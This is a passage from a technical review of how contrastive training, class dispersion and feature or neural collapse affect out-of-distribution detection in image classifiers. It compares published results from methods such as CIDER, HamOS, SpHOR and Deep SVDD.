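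With upside-down copies, Con₂ reached 95.3% on CIFAR-10, the best result in Ryser and colleagues' comparison of methods trained only on the normal class. So a method can do well while separating individual normal images, as long as it also gathers them into a cluster. Ryser and colleagues didn't test Con₂ without the second part of the loss, so it isn't clear how much the separation contributes.

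The transformed images must also be recognisably different from the originals. A photograph of a mole has no natural top or bottom, so turning it upside down produces another ordinary photograph. On melanoma, upside-down copies gave 83.3%, while colour-inverted copies gave 91.8%.

### Does any remedy isolate uniformity?

The remedies all improve on plain contrastive training in at least some tests, but each changes more than uniformity.

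| Method | Attraction | Repulsion between normal images | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution augmentation (Sohn and colleagues) | Between copies of one image | Kept, with less weight | Adds rotated images |
| FIRM (Lunardi and colleagues) | Between all normal images | Outweighed by attraction | Adds synthetic outliers |
| Elsa (Han and colleagues) | Towards several prototypes | Only in the first stage | Uses labelled anomalies |
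| COCA (Wang and colleagues) | Towards one centre | Replaced by a minimum variation | Learns to reconstruct encodings |
| Mean-shifted loss | Between copies of one image | Acts around the normal mean | Starts from a pretrained network |
| UniCon-HA | Between all normal images | Outweighed by attraction | Adds rotated images, pair weights and losses at several layers |
| Con₂ (Ryser and colleagues) | Within clusters and between versions of one image | Kept in one part of the loss | Adds transformed images |

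Lunardi and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled, since it changes only the choice of positives. But treating all normal images as positives strengthens alignment across the class and reduces uniformity at the same time. They also don't report uniformity measurements, so one can't check how much it changed or whether larger changes went with better detection.

A researcher could test this more directly by training one-class encoders on a weighted sum of Wang and Isola's separate losses, L_align and L_uniform, and varying only the weight on L_uniform while keeping the images, batch size and number of updates fixed. Measuring uniformity and AUROC in the same layer would show whether detection falls steadily as the embeddings spread out or is best at an intermediate level of uniformity.

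## Does spreading the classes apart improve detection?

Spreading the classes apart can sharply reduce the number of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts, but it usually raises AUROC by only a point or two and lowers it for some kinds of image. The usual explanation for the benefit is that unfamiliar images lie between classes, but the measured angles fit this explanation only loosely.

### Uniform classes instead of uniform images

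With only one normal class, uniformity spreads the normal images themselves over the sphere, but with many classes, each class can stay in a tight cluster while the clusters spread out evenly. Ten small clusters leave most of the sphere empty however evenly they are spaced, so Sohn and colleagues' objection to uniformity doesn't apply to this arrangement.

Ming and colleagues built a training method on this distinction, called CIDER (compactness and dispersion regularised learning). Wang and Isola's uniformity loss pushes randomly chosen images apart, whereas CIDER pushes class means apart. It keeps a running average direction μ_c for each of the *C* classes and uses two losses:

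$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{z_i^\top \mu_{c(i)}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_i^\top \mu_j/\tau}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k} \log\Big(\sum_{l \neq k} e^{\mu_k \cdot \mu_l/\tau}\Big) - \log(C-1).$$

The compactness loss pulls each image towards the mean of its own class, *c*(*i*), and the dispersion loss pushes the class means apart. CIDER minimises the dispersion loss plus twice the compactness loss, at a temperature of 0.1.

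The compactness loss already separates the classes to some extent, because its denominator pushes each image away from the other class means. But this effect weakens early. If each of ten classes has collapsed to a point and all pairs are equally far apart, the compactness loss is 0.059 at 60° and 0.0004 at 90°, so moving the classes further apart barely reduces it. Over the same range, the dispersion loss falls from 5 to 0.

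### The angles on CIFAR-10

Ming and colleagues measured three properties of the resulting embeddings. Dispersion is the average cosine between pairs of class means, and compactness is the average cosine between an image and its own class mean. They convert both to degrees, so higher dispersion means wider spacing between classes and lower compactness means tighter classes. Separability is how much further an unfamiliar image lies from its nearest class mean than a familiar image does, averaged over five datasets of unfamiliar images.

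These figures can be used to calculate the margin of a point midway between two classes. The midpoint lies half the dispersion angle from each class mean, and a typical class member lies at the compactness angle from its own class mean. The margin is the difference between these two angles.

| Training loss | Dispersion | Compactness | Margin of a midpoint | Measured separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
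| Cross-entropy | 67.2° | 24.5° | 9.1° | 12.0° |
| SupCon | 75.5° | 22.1° | 15.7° | 29.9° |
| CIDER | 87.5° | 21.4° | 22.4° | 42.5° |

The margin grows by 6.7° from SupCon to CIDER. Wider spacing between classes accounts for 6.0° of that and tighter classes for only 0.7°. The split is more even from cross-entropy to SupCon, with 4.2° from wider spacing and 2.5° from tighter classes.

The calculation uses the average angle between classes, but the closest pairs cause the problems. With ten classes, and so 45 pairs, CIDER's average of 87.5° would be the same if cats and dogs were only 40° apart and the other 44 pairs averaged about 88.5°. A fox midway between the cats and the dogs would then be 20° from both means, closer than a typical cat is to the cat mean.

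Classes can overlap completely without the average cosine showing it. If five classes sit at one pole of the sphere and five at the opposite pole, the average cosine is −1/9, the same as for a perfect simplex.

The simplex also limits dispersion to 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for a hundred, so CIDER's ten classes were within 9° of the maximum. A hundred classes leave even less room, since random directions in 128 dimensions already average 90° apart. But the closest two of 100 random directions would be only about 71° apart, so most of the possible improvement is in the closest pairs. In a study of image classification, however, *Keep your distance* (2025) found that the minimum distance between class prototypes could not predict accuracy on its own.

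### From wider angles to better detection

On CIFAR-10, the wider angles made almost no difference to AUROC. SupCon scored 97.4% with a Mahalanobis detector and CIDER scored 97.3%, although CIDER's separability was 42% higher. FPR95 improved slightly, from 14.6% to 13.0%. Separability compares two averages, while AUROC depends on how much the two groups overlap, and with SupCon they already overlapped little.

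CIFAR-100 is harder and leaves more room for improvement. With a nearest-neighbour detector, CIDER lowered FPR95 from SupCon's 60.2% to 46.9% and raised AUROC from 86.1% to 87.7%. Ming and colleagues trained networks with each loss alone to find out which was responsible for the improvement. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Unfamiliar images | Compactness only | Dispersion only | Both | Effect of adding dispersion |
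|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN (scenes) | 85.8 | 69.8 | 96.3 | +10.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 91.3 | 46.5 | 95.2 | +3.8 |
| Textures | 87.2 | 44.3 | 90.4 | +3.2 |
| iSUN (scenes) | 84.5 | 55.0 | 83.0 | −1.5 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 79.6 | 54.8 | 73.4 | −6.2 |
| Average | 85.7 | 54.1 | 87.7 | +2.0 |

Dispersion alone is useless because nothing gathers the images around their class means. The network trained only for dispersion classified 2% of familiar images correctly, compared with about 75% for the other two networks.

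Ming and colleagues conclude that dispersion is "key" to strong detection, but the average gain comes from one dataset, LSUN. Without it, adding dispersion lowers the average from 85.7% to 85.5%. The type of image doesn't explain the pattern, since LSUN, iSUN and Places365 all consist of scenes.

The fall on Places365 may partly be an artefact of the test. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for OOD detection, removed 1,305 Places365 images because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. CIFAR-100 has classes such as mountain, forest and bridge, so a detector is penalised for treating a Places365 photograph of a mountain as familiar. The fall is also weak evidence of harm, because it was 6.2 points in one comparison, and the AUROC on Places365 had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs of CIDER.

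### Do unfamiliar images land between classes?

The argument for dispersion assumes that unfamiliar inputs fall between the known classes. Ming and colleagues give the example of a fox, which resembles both cats and dogs. If the network places the fox between the two, moving cats and dogs apart also moves each of them away from the fox.

Spreading the classes apart won't help detect every unfamiliar input. Ten class means span at most ten of the 128 dimensions, and an image at a right angle to all of them is 90° from every class, however the classes are spaced. An image that lands inside the dog cluster stays there when the cluster moves. Wider spacing can only help with inputs that share features with several classes, and even then it might lead the network to place a fox image in the dog cluster.

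The CIFAR-10 measurements suggest that few unfamiliar images lie midway between two classes. Adding CIDER's separability to its compactness puts an average unfamiliar image about 64° from the nearest class mean, whereas a midpoint would be only 44° away. A point equally close to five class means that are at right angles to one another is 63° from each, so the average unfamiliar image would have to lie between about five classes, or partly outside the space that the class means span. Images from CIFAR-100, the near-OOD dataset, were closer, at about 53°. Their separability also rose less than most when the loss changed from SupCon to CIDER, by 7.5° compared with 6° for textures, 14° for SVHN and 20° for LSUN.

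*Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests the assumption more directly. Its method, HamOS, generates artificial embeddings between neighbouring classes, starting from their midpoints, and trains the network to treat them as belonging to no class. HamOS also uses CIDER's losses and an ordinary classification loss. The paper compares it with SupCon, CIDER, NPOS and PALM. NPOS generates artificial outliers in sparse regions, and PALM gives each class several prototypes. All the methods started with a pretrained network and trained for 20 more passes through the data. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results, with the midpoint's margin calculated as before.

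| Method | Dispersion | Compactness | Margin of a midpoint | Separability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon | 53.7° | 15.9° | 10.9° | 20.6° | 94.9% |
| CIDER | 95.5° | 34.7° | 13.1° | 59.0° | 95.8% |
| NPOS | 90.6° | 31.9° | 13.4° | 70.5° | 96.6% |
| PALM | 93.7° | 40.9° | 6.0° | 53.1° | 90.5% |
| HamOS | 86.5° | 34.7° | 8.6° | 78.7° | 97.1% |

CIDER's classes were nearly as far apart as ten classes can be, yet two methods whose classes were closer together detected unfamiliar inputs better. Compared with SupCon, CIDER widened the spacing by 42° but also made the classes much looser, so the margin, which combines spacing and looseness, grew by only 2° and AUROC by 0.9 points. PALM's wide spacing didn't make up for its very loose classes. Neither spacing nor looseness is enough on its own, but the margin ranks the first four methods in the same order as AUROC does.

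HamOS is the exception, with the best detection despite a small margin. Adding its separability and compactness gives an average angle of about 113° between an unfamiliar image and the nearest class mean. No point between two classes is more than 90° from both, so these images must lie on a side of the sphere that faces away from all the classes. Such a side exists only when the class means lean towards a common direction. In a perfect simplex the class means sum to zero, so the cosines between any point and the class means also sum to zero, and no point can be more than 90° from its nearest class mean. Maximum dispersion therefore removes the region where HamOS appears to place unfamiliar images.

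### A theorem about false positives

Dispersion also has a theoretical defence. Zou, Wan and colleagues, in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in 2025, derive the relation

$$\text{FPR} \propto \frac{r_{\text{within}}}{r_{\text{between}}},$$

where FPR is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts, r_within is the average distance from an embedding to its class mean, and r_between is the average distance between class means.

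The proof first sets a threshold that rejects at most a fraction α of familiar inputs. Chebyshev's inequality guarantees this for any distribution of scores if the threshold lies 1/√α standard deviations from the mean, or about 4.5 for α = 5%. The detector then accepts a ball around each class mean, and the ball shrinks as the class becomes tighter. The proof also assumes that unfamiliar inputs occupy a region whose size grows with the distance between classes. Moving the classes apart therefore spreads the unfamiliar inputs over a larger region, so fewer of them fall inside the balls.

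The benefit of dispersion comes from that last assumption, which doesn't suit a hypersphere because the sphere's area is fixed. If unfamiliar inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the share accepted is the fraction of the sphere covered by the caps around the class means. Moving the caps doesn't change that fraction unless they overlap. The proof gives the ratio raised to the power of the embedding dimension, not the stated proportion. In 128 dimensions, a 10% fall in the ratio would then cut false positives by a factor of about 700,000. The theorem is better read as an argument that, under its assumption, dispersion reduces false positives, not as an estimate of how much.

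According to a second theorem, the best arrangement of class means has the largest sum of squared distances, and only a simplex achieves it. The uniqueness claim is wrong, because any class means that sum to zero achieve the same total, including five classes at each of two opposite poles. The training method avoids this problem because its loss penalises every pair of classes separately for deviating from the simplex angle, so the polar arrangement has a high loss.

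Zou and colleagues compute maximally dispersed class means before training, then hold them fixed while the network learns to place images near them. On CIFAR-100, this gave an FPR95 of 43.5% and an AUROC of 87.8%, compared with 48.9% and 87.4% in their own run of CIDER. Ming and colleagues had reported an AUROC of 87.7% for CIDER, so guaranteeing maximum dispersion improved AUROC very little.

Fixing the class means in advance also lets researchers choose the angle between them. Zou and colleagues trained networks at four angles, the last of which is the simplex maximum. The table gives results in per cent, averaged over the five datasets used in the CIDER ablation, along with AUROC for three of those datasets.

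| Angle between classes | FPR95 | AUROC | LSUN | iSUN | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 55.2 | 84.9 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 71.3 |
| 60° | 48.7 | 87.5 | 91.4 | 86.8 | 73.1 |
| 90° | 45.3 | 87.6 | 96.2 | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| 90.6° | 43.5 | 87.8 | 96.2 | 85.2 | 69.0 |

This is the most direct evidence on the question, since it varies only the spacing. FPR95 improves at every step. AUROC rises by 2.6 points between 30° and 60° but by only 0.3 points after that. For iSUN and Places365, it is highest at 60°. The wider spacing is unlikely to explain the improvement in the last row, because the classes moved by only 0.6°. In repeated runs at the maximum angle, FPR95 had a standard deviation of 3.7 points, about twice the 1.8-point difference between the last two rows.

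### Separating classes that look alike

Open-set recognition concentrates on new classes that closely resemble the known ones, such as unseen species of bird. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, designed a training method for this problem. Its main loss for an image *i* is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{C} S_{ik}\, z_i^\top \mu_k + \log \sum_{k=1}^{C} e^{z_i^\top \mu_k/\tau}.$$

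Here μ_k is a trainable vector for class *k*, and S_ik is the share of the image's label that belongs to that class. With ordinary labels, this is CIDER's compactness loss. The shares matter because SpHOR also trains on blends of two images (Mixup) and on softened labels.

Bahavan and colleagues present the two terms as proof that the loss promotes alignment and uniformity. The first term aligns images with their class vectors. The second isn't uniformity in Wang and Isola's sense, because it compares images with class vectors rather than with one another. If the class vectors are at right angles, the second term on its own is smallest when every image is at the same point, directly opposite the average of those vectors.

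Together, the two terms push ambiguous images away from the class vectors. If a label is divided equally among *C* classes, the first term pulls the image towards the average class vector. If the class vectors are at right angles, this average has length 1/√*C*, so with a hundred classes the pull is a tenth as strong as usual. The second term, which pushes the image away from the class vectors, then dominates. Training on blends therefore teaches the network to keep mixed features away from every class, which helps detection if unfamiliar images actually have such features.

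Bahavan and colleagues warn that the loss doesn't ensure the class vectors spread out. They add a penalty on the squared cosine between each pair of vectors, which favours right angles instead of a simplex. The next table shows the penalty's effect on networks trained from scratch. The easy column gives AUROC for new classes that are less similar to the known ones, and the hard column gives it for new classes that are more similar. TinyImageNet has only one test set.

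| Known classes | Dispersion | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 77.2° → 81.2° | 86.9 → 87.5 | 75.2 → 77.5 |
| Cars | 81.2° → 82.4° | 92.8 → 93.0 | 80.8 → 81.0 |
| Aircraft | 78.1° → 80.3° | 89.7 → 89.7 | 82.6 → 81.5 |
| TinyImageNet | 74.3° → 83.3° | 83.8 → 84.1 | – |

Dispersion rose in all four cases, but the size of the increase had little relation to the change in detection. TinyImageNet's classes moved 9° further apart and AUROC rose by 0.3 points, while the aircraft classes moved apart and detection of hard new classes got worse. When training started from an ImageNet-pretrained network, the penalty lowered AUROC on the hard classes for birds, cars and aircraft by 0.2 to 1.2 points. Mixup and softened labels had a much larger effect, together raising average AUROC from 86.9% to 93.0% on easy classes and from 79.4% to 83.2% on hard ones.

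### Should all classes be equally far apart?

A simplex puts cats as far from dogs as from trucks, so the distances between class means don't reflect which classes are alike. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (2025) instead arranges the classes according to a hierarchy, with related classes close together. It uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows quickly with distance from the centre, so the hierarchy fits without much distortion. The method's near-OOD AUROC was 78.5%, compared with 75.4% for CIDER. Detecting similar-looking inputs therefore doesn't require wide, equal spacing, although the two methods also use different kinds of space.

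PALM did slightly better still on that near-OOD test, at 79.0%, by allowing each class to have several centres. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) argues that the number of centres should also vary between classes, because a fixed number is too many for simple classes and too few for diverse ones. When a class has several centres, the angle between class means no longer describes the gaps that an unfamiliar image could fall into, because two classes can have distant means but neighbouring clusters.

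## When does too much alignment hide unfamiliar inputs?

Alignment hides an unfamiliar input when training teaches the network to ignore whatever makes that input unfamiliar. Tight classes don't harm detection by themselves, and in several experiments the layers with the tightest classes detected unfamiliar inputs best. Detection depends on how far unfamiliar inputs lie from a class relative to the spread within the class.

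### Total collapse

In the extreme case, a network gives every input the same embedding. All positive pairs then align perfectly, every score is constant and AUROC is 0.5. One-class training can easily end up in this state, as the loss of Deep SVDD shows. *Constrained Adaptive Projection with Pretrained Features for Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives this loss as the average squared distance from the centre plus a penalty on large weights:

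$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\|f(x) - c\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2,$$

where *f* is the network, *w* is the list of all its weights, *c* is the centre and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all the weights are zero, the network outputs one vector *c*₀ whatever the input. If *c* equals *c*₀, both terms are zero and no other network can do better. The detector is supposed to flag inputs far from *c*, but now every input lies exactly on it. The radius of the normal region shrinks to zero as well, as *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out.

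*One-Class Classification* (2021), a survey, lists three design choices that Deep SVDD's creators warned against for this reason. A trainable centre can move to wherever the constant output is. Bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output, let a network with zero weights produce any centre. A unit with a bounded activation function can act like a bias, because its output is nearly constant when it is pushed to its limit. Sohn and colleagues mention other precautions, such as first training the network to reconstruct its inputs, adding noise, or having it classify simulated outliers. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls how to prevent collapse a recurring question in one-class learning.

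Contrastive losses avoid total collapse because they push negatives away from the anchor. With one positive and 62 negatives, a constant embedding has a loss of log 63, or about 4.1. Moving the negatives to right angles with the anchor lowers the loss to 2.2 at a temperature of 0.5.

A low Deep SVDD loss doesn't prove that a network has collapsed, because the loss is computed only on normal training images. If a network mapped every normal image to *c* and all other images far from it, the first term of the loss would also be zero, and the network would be a perfect detector. But its weights would have to be nonzero, which the second term penalises.

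### Ignoring a new attribute

Less extreme forms of alignment can also hide unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a network learns to classify cars by shape from photographs of white, black and red cars. The supervised contrastive loss treats all cars of one shape as positives for one another, so perfect alignment gives a white saloon and a red saloon the same embedding. If the network achieves this by ignoring colour, it gives a green saloon that embedding too, although it never trained on a green car.

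If the green cars come in the same mix of shapes as the familiar ones, the two groups have identical distributions of embeddings, and therefore of any score computed from them. A green car is as likely to score above a familiar car as below it, so AUROC is 0.5. Perfect uniformity is less damaging, because a detector could still use the likelihood ratio if the distribution of the outliers' embeddings were known. For the green cars, the likelihood ratio is 1 everywhere, so even thousands of labelled examples wouldn't help.

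Training without labels can hide unfamiliar inputs in the same way. Instance discrimination usually changes the colours of the copies it makes of each image, so differently coloured versions of one car become a positive pair.

The argument holds only if the network ignores colours it has never seen. Perfect alignment on the training images doesn't guarantee this, because a network could treat white, black and red alike and still react to green.

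Work on uncertainty calls this problem feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) describes it as unfamiliar inputs landing in familiar regions of the embedding, where distance and density scores can't flag them. When the two groups overlap, detection is "impossible in principle", according to *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024). A common remedy is to limit how much the network *h* can shrink or stretch distances:

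$$L_1\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \;\le\; L_2\, d(x_1, x_2).$$

This is a bi-Lipschitz constraint. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) explains that the upper bound keeps the network from being too sensitive to meaningless noise, while the lower bound keeps it from merging different inputs. The lower bound also rules out perfect alignment, because if two different copies of a photograph share an embedding, the middle of the inequality is zero while the left side is positive.

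The constraint depends on the distance *d*. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls for a distance that measures differences in meaning, which a pixel-by-pixel comparison doesn't do. Someone then has to decide in advance whether a difference in colour counts as a difference in meaning.

Preserving every attribute can also hurt performance. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) compared two ways of preventing feature collapse. When the network was trained to reconstruct its input, some attributes still vanished completely. Bi-Lipschitz constraints helped, mostly because of connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. But when the researchers forced a network trained on MNIST digits to encode colour, it performed worse on coloured digits. They suggest that attributes irrelevant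 to the task can introduce misleading correlations.

### Shrinking a class is harmless in itself

A simple model separates the harmful kind of alignment from the harmless kind. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the scores of unfamiliar inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by δ. The difference between one unfamiliar and one familiar score then has mean δ and variance 2σ². AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

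$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. To accept 95% of familiar inputs, the threshold must be 1.645σ above their mean, so FPR95 is Φ(1.645 − δ/σ).

| δ/σ | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 74% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 9% |

Only the ratio δ/σ matters. If training shrinks all distances to a tenth, both quantities shrink equally and detection doesn't change.

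Suppose that an unfamiliar colour shifts a car's score by 3, and that ordinary variation in lighting and viewpoint gives familiar cars' scores a standard deviation of 1. If training halves this standard deviation but cuts the shift to a tenth, the ratio of shift to standard deviation falls from 3 to 0.6 and AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.66, even though the class is twice as tight. If training halves the standard deviation without changing the shift, the ratio rises to 6 and detection is almost perfect.

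When the two groups have different spreads, √2σ becomes √(σ²_in + σ²_out), so making the familiar class more compact can raise AUROC only so far. If both spreads equal δ at first, AUROC is 0.76. Shrinking the familiar class to a single point raises it only to 0.84, because the unfamiliar scores still vary.

### Which attributes does training erase?

*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* gives a mathematical version of the car example. Each input in its model is the sum of a class feature (such as dog or cat), a subclass feature (such as fluffy or not fluffy), an irrelevant feature (such as grass or forest in the background) and noise. The encoder is linear, *f*(*x*) = *Wx* + *b*. If an unfamiliar input differs from a familiar one by δ along the subclass direction *v*, their embeddings differ by δ*Wv*.

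In this model, every encoder that minimises the supervised loss maps all training examples of a class to the same embedding. Some of these encoders still have a sizeable *Wv*, so their embeddings of new inputs vary with subclass. The encoder with the smallest weights has *Wv* = 0, so no score computed from its embedding could detect a change in the subclass feature.

The paper also describes a test on a real network, trained on CIFAR-100 using only the labels of its 20 groups. The test measured how well a linear classifier could recover the 100 original classes, or subclasses, from the embeddings. Subclass accuracy rose for about 200 passes through the data, reaching around 80% for some subclasses, and then declined. It ended at 26.1% with the supervised loss, while a weighted sum of the supervised and label-free losses reached 41.4%. A network that identified every group correctly and guessed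 among its five classes would score 20%, so the embeddings trained with the supervised loss alone retained little subclass information.

Losing subclass information makes it harder to detect a new subclass within a familiar group, such as a new kind of vehicle. But the experiment measured classification of known subclasses, so it provides only indirect evidence about detection.

Training without labels can lose information through feature suppression, in which easy features crowd out harder ones. In the paper's linear model, if the embedding has too few dimensions, the simplest solution keeps only the features that vary most between images. When the researchers added an easy but useless signal to CIFAR-100 images, increasing the network's width from 4 to 128 raised subclass accuracy from 11.7% to 38.5%.

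A wider embedding doesn't help when the image alterations disturb the useful features more than the useless ones. The paper cites earlier work on digits moving over colourful backgrounds, where the network learned the background at the expense of the digits, especially if the alterations left the colours unchanged. Changing the colours removes this shortcut but also teaches the network to ignore colour. The choice of alterations therefore affects which kinds of unfamiliar input can be detected from the embedding.

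### Neural collapse and detection

Late in training, classifiers tend towards the same collapsed simplex that minimises the supervised contrastive loss, and their weight vectors line up with the class means. In this pattern, called neural collapse, variation within each class shrinks towards zero. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) connects it to feature collapse, where different inputs get identical features, by noting that inputs from the same class then get nearly identical features. If this were enough to hide unfamiliar inputs, layers with strong neural collapse should be poor at detecting them.

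Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found the opposite in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. They trained classifiers on a hundred ImageNet classes, with an extra loss in the backbone that resists collapse by pushing each embedding away from its nearest neighbour on the unit sphere. To encourage collapse after the backbone, they added a two-layer projector, fixed its weights in a simplex arrangement and scaled its output to length one.

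They measured collapse with

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{trace}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, † marks the pseudo-inverse and *C* is the number of classes. A lower NC1 means stronger collapse. For detection they used the energy score, which combines the classifier's outputs for all classes. They also trained new classifiers on the embeddings of eight other datasets, such as flowers, birds and pets, to see how much information each layer kept about unfamiliar images. The table gives averages over those datasets, and lower is better in the last two columns.

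| Network and layer | NC1 | FPR95 | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17, backbone | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| VGG17, projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |
| ResNet18, backbone | 1.76 | 86.2% | 47.7% |
| ResNet18, projector | 0.34 | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny, backbone | 5.77 | 90.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny, projector | 2.75 | 83.2% | 63.5% |

In all five networks tested, the more collapsed layer was better for detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse for learning new classes. Under the normal model, VGG17's improvement in detection corresponds to an increase in δ/σ from about 0.5 to 1.3.

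A layer can lose information and still detect unfamiliar inputs better, as happened with the flower photographs. In VGG17, the error in telling flower species apart rose from 25.1% in the backbone to 64.5% in the projector, while FPR95 for flowers fell from 81.8% to 42.4%. Flagging a flower requires only the information that separates flowers from the hundred familiar classes. The projector kept enough of that information, though it lost much of what distinguishes one flower species from another.

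Detection failed on photographs of aircraft at both layers, with FPR95 above 99%. The familiar classes include "wing", which may explain why these photographs were mistaken for familiar inputs.

### Does more collapse always help?

The projector is deeper than the backbone and also classifies familiar images more accurately, so collapse may not be why it detects unfamiliar inputs better. A fairer comparison keeps the layer fixed. Harun and colleagues tested many versions of VGG17, and the table lists ten of them by the projector's NC1.

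| Version of VGG17 | NC1 of projector | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights also fixed | 0.088 | 69.5% |
| No spreading loss in the backbone | 0.260 | 67.5% |
| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.7% |
| Batch normalisation | 0.372 | 69.5% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.4% |
| Main version | 0.393 | 65.1% |
| Stronger spreading loss | 0.428 | 65.9% |
| Squared-error loss | 0.469 | 71.8% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.0% |
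| No length normalisation | 0.579 | 68.9% |

The correlation between NC1 and FPR95 across these versions is only 0.07, or 0.2 without the one-layer projector. The most collapsed version was worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs than the main one. The spreading loss made the projector slightly less collapsed and improved detection by 2.4 points. ViT-Tiny is also an exception to the rule that more collapse improves detection. Harun and colleagues' design had a higher NC1 than an ordinary version of the network (2.75 against 2.47) but a lower FPR95 (83.2% against 90.2%).

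Across the layers of one VGG17 network, by contrast, NC1 had a correlation of 0.77 with detection error. The comparison within the projector is the better test because layers differ in much more than collapse, although the projector's versions also differ in several ways. That comparison gives little support to the claim that more collapse always improves detection.

### Length normalisation

Haas, Yolland and Rabus linked neural collapse to better detection in a 2023 study in which they scaled the features before the classifier to length one during training. According to Harun and colleagues, this induced neural collapse and separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) instead describes the study as showing that near-collapsed features harmed detection and that normalisation partly repaired this. The study's title links neural collapse with "improved"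 detection, which fits Harun and colleagues' account.

In Harun and colleagues' test, normalising the projector's output lowered NC1 from 0.58 to 0.39 and average FPR95 from 68.9% to 65.1%. Nearly all of the drop in FPR95 came from flowers (62.4% to 42.4%) and pets (85.3% to 76.3%), while FPR95 rose for artistic renderings of ImageNet classes (57.4% to 60.9%). Normalisation also removes the length of the embedding, so its effect can't be attributed to collapse alone.

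### Detectors that rely on collapse

Some detectors use the geometry of neural collapse directly. In *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) proved that under full collapse, once the overall mean is subtracted, a training feature points along the weight vector of its predicted class. Their detector scores how closely a new feature follows that direction and adds a term for the feature's length. They argue that training does not push unfamiliar features to line up this way. In the normal model, collapse would shrink σ and leave δ mostly unchanged.

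Liu and Qin's detector doesn't need complete collapse to work. After the network had trained for 50 passes through CIFAR-10, the detector already had an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN, compared with 91.3% when the highest class probability was used as the score. But the directional score depends on how strongly familiar images cluster, and they report that this score is weaker on an ImageNet network with loose clusters.

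Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) use the angle between a feature and the subspace that contains most of the variation in the training features in *EPA*. Familiar features should lie close to this subspace. On ImageNet, the angle alone had an average AUROC of 90.9% over four datasets and three networks, and adding the entropy of the class probabilities raised it to 92.7%. The angle can flag an unfamiliar input only if the network preserves some of that input's features outside the subspace.

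Results from both detectors show that unfamiliar inputs are often embedded away from collapsed classes. Neither paper varied the amount of collapse to see whether detection improved with it.

### Evidence of harm

The most direct evidence that tight classes can hurt detection comes from *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026). Ray trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss, which penalises the distance between each embedding and the centre of its class. The detector used a Mahalanobis distance on features from two layers, and the unfamiliar inputs were house numbers, fifty CIFAR-100 classes and random noise. CenterLoss improved classification but lowered average detection AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. Ray attributes the drop to overly tight clusters, which narrow the margins between classes and distort the covariance used in the Mahalanobis score.

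A difference of 1.2 points is weak evidence when the networks come from one fixed random seed. Ray also trained the final stage of the detector on 5,000 house-number images, so the detector had already seen the kind of outlier used in one of the three tests.

Two other papers attribute particular failures to collapse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse confines variation to the few directions that separate the classes, so detectors miss simple geometric patterns. This could help explain why a CIFAR-100 network may reject handwritten digits less reliably than photographs. *Beyond the Class Subspace* finds a particularly severe loss of dimensions when all the training data come from a single domain. In both cases, detection suffers because the embedding loses directions in which unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, and the tight clustering of classes is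 only a side effect.

### Pulling test images towards the classes

A detector might move each test embedding towards the nearest class before scoring it, on the assumption that familiar inputs belong near their class. Wang and Xiao (2026) tested this idea in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using trained classifiers without retraining them. They chose training embeddings as anchors and moved each test embedding over the unit sphere as if the anchors were pulling it. The score was the embedding's highest similarity to any class along the path.

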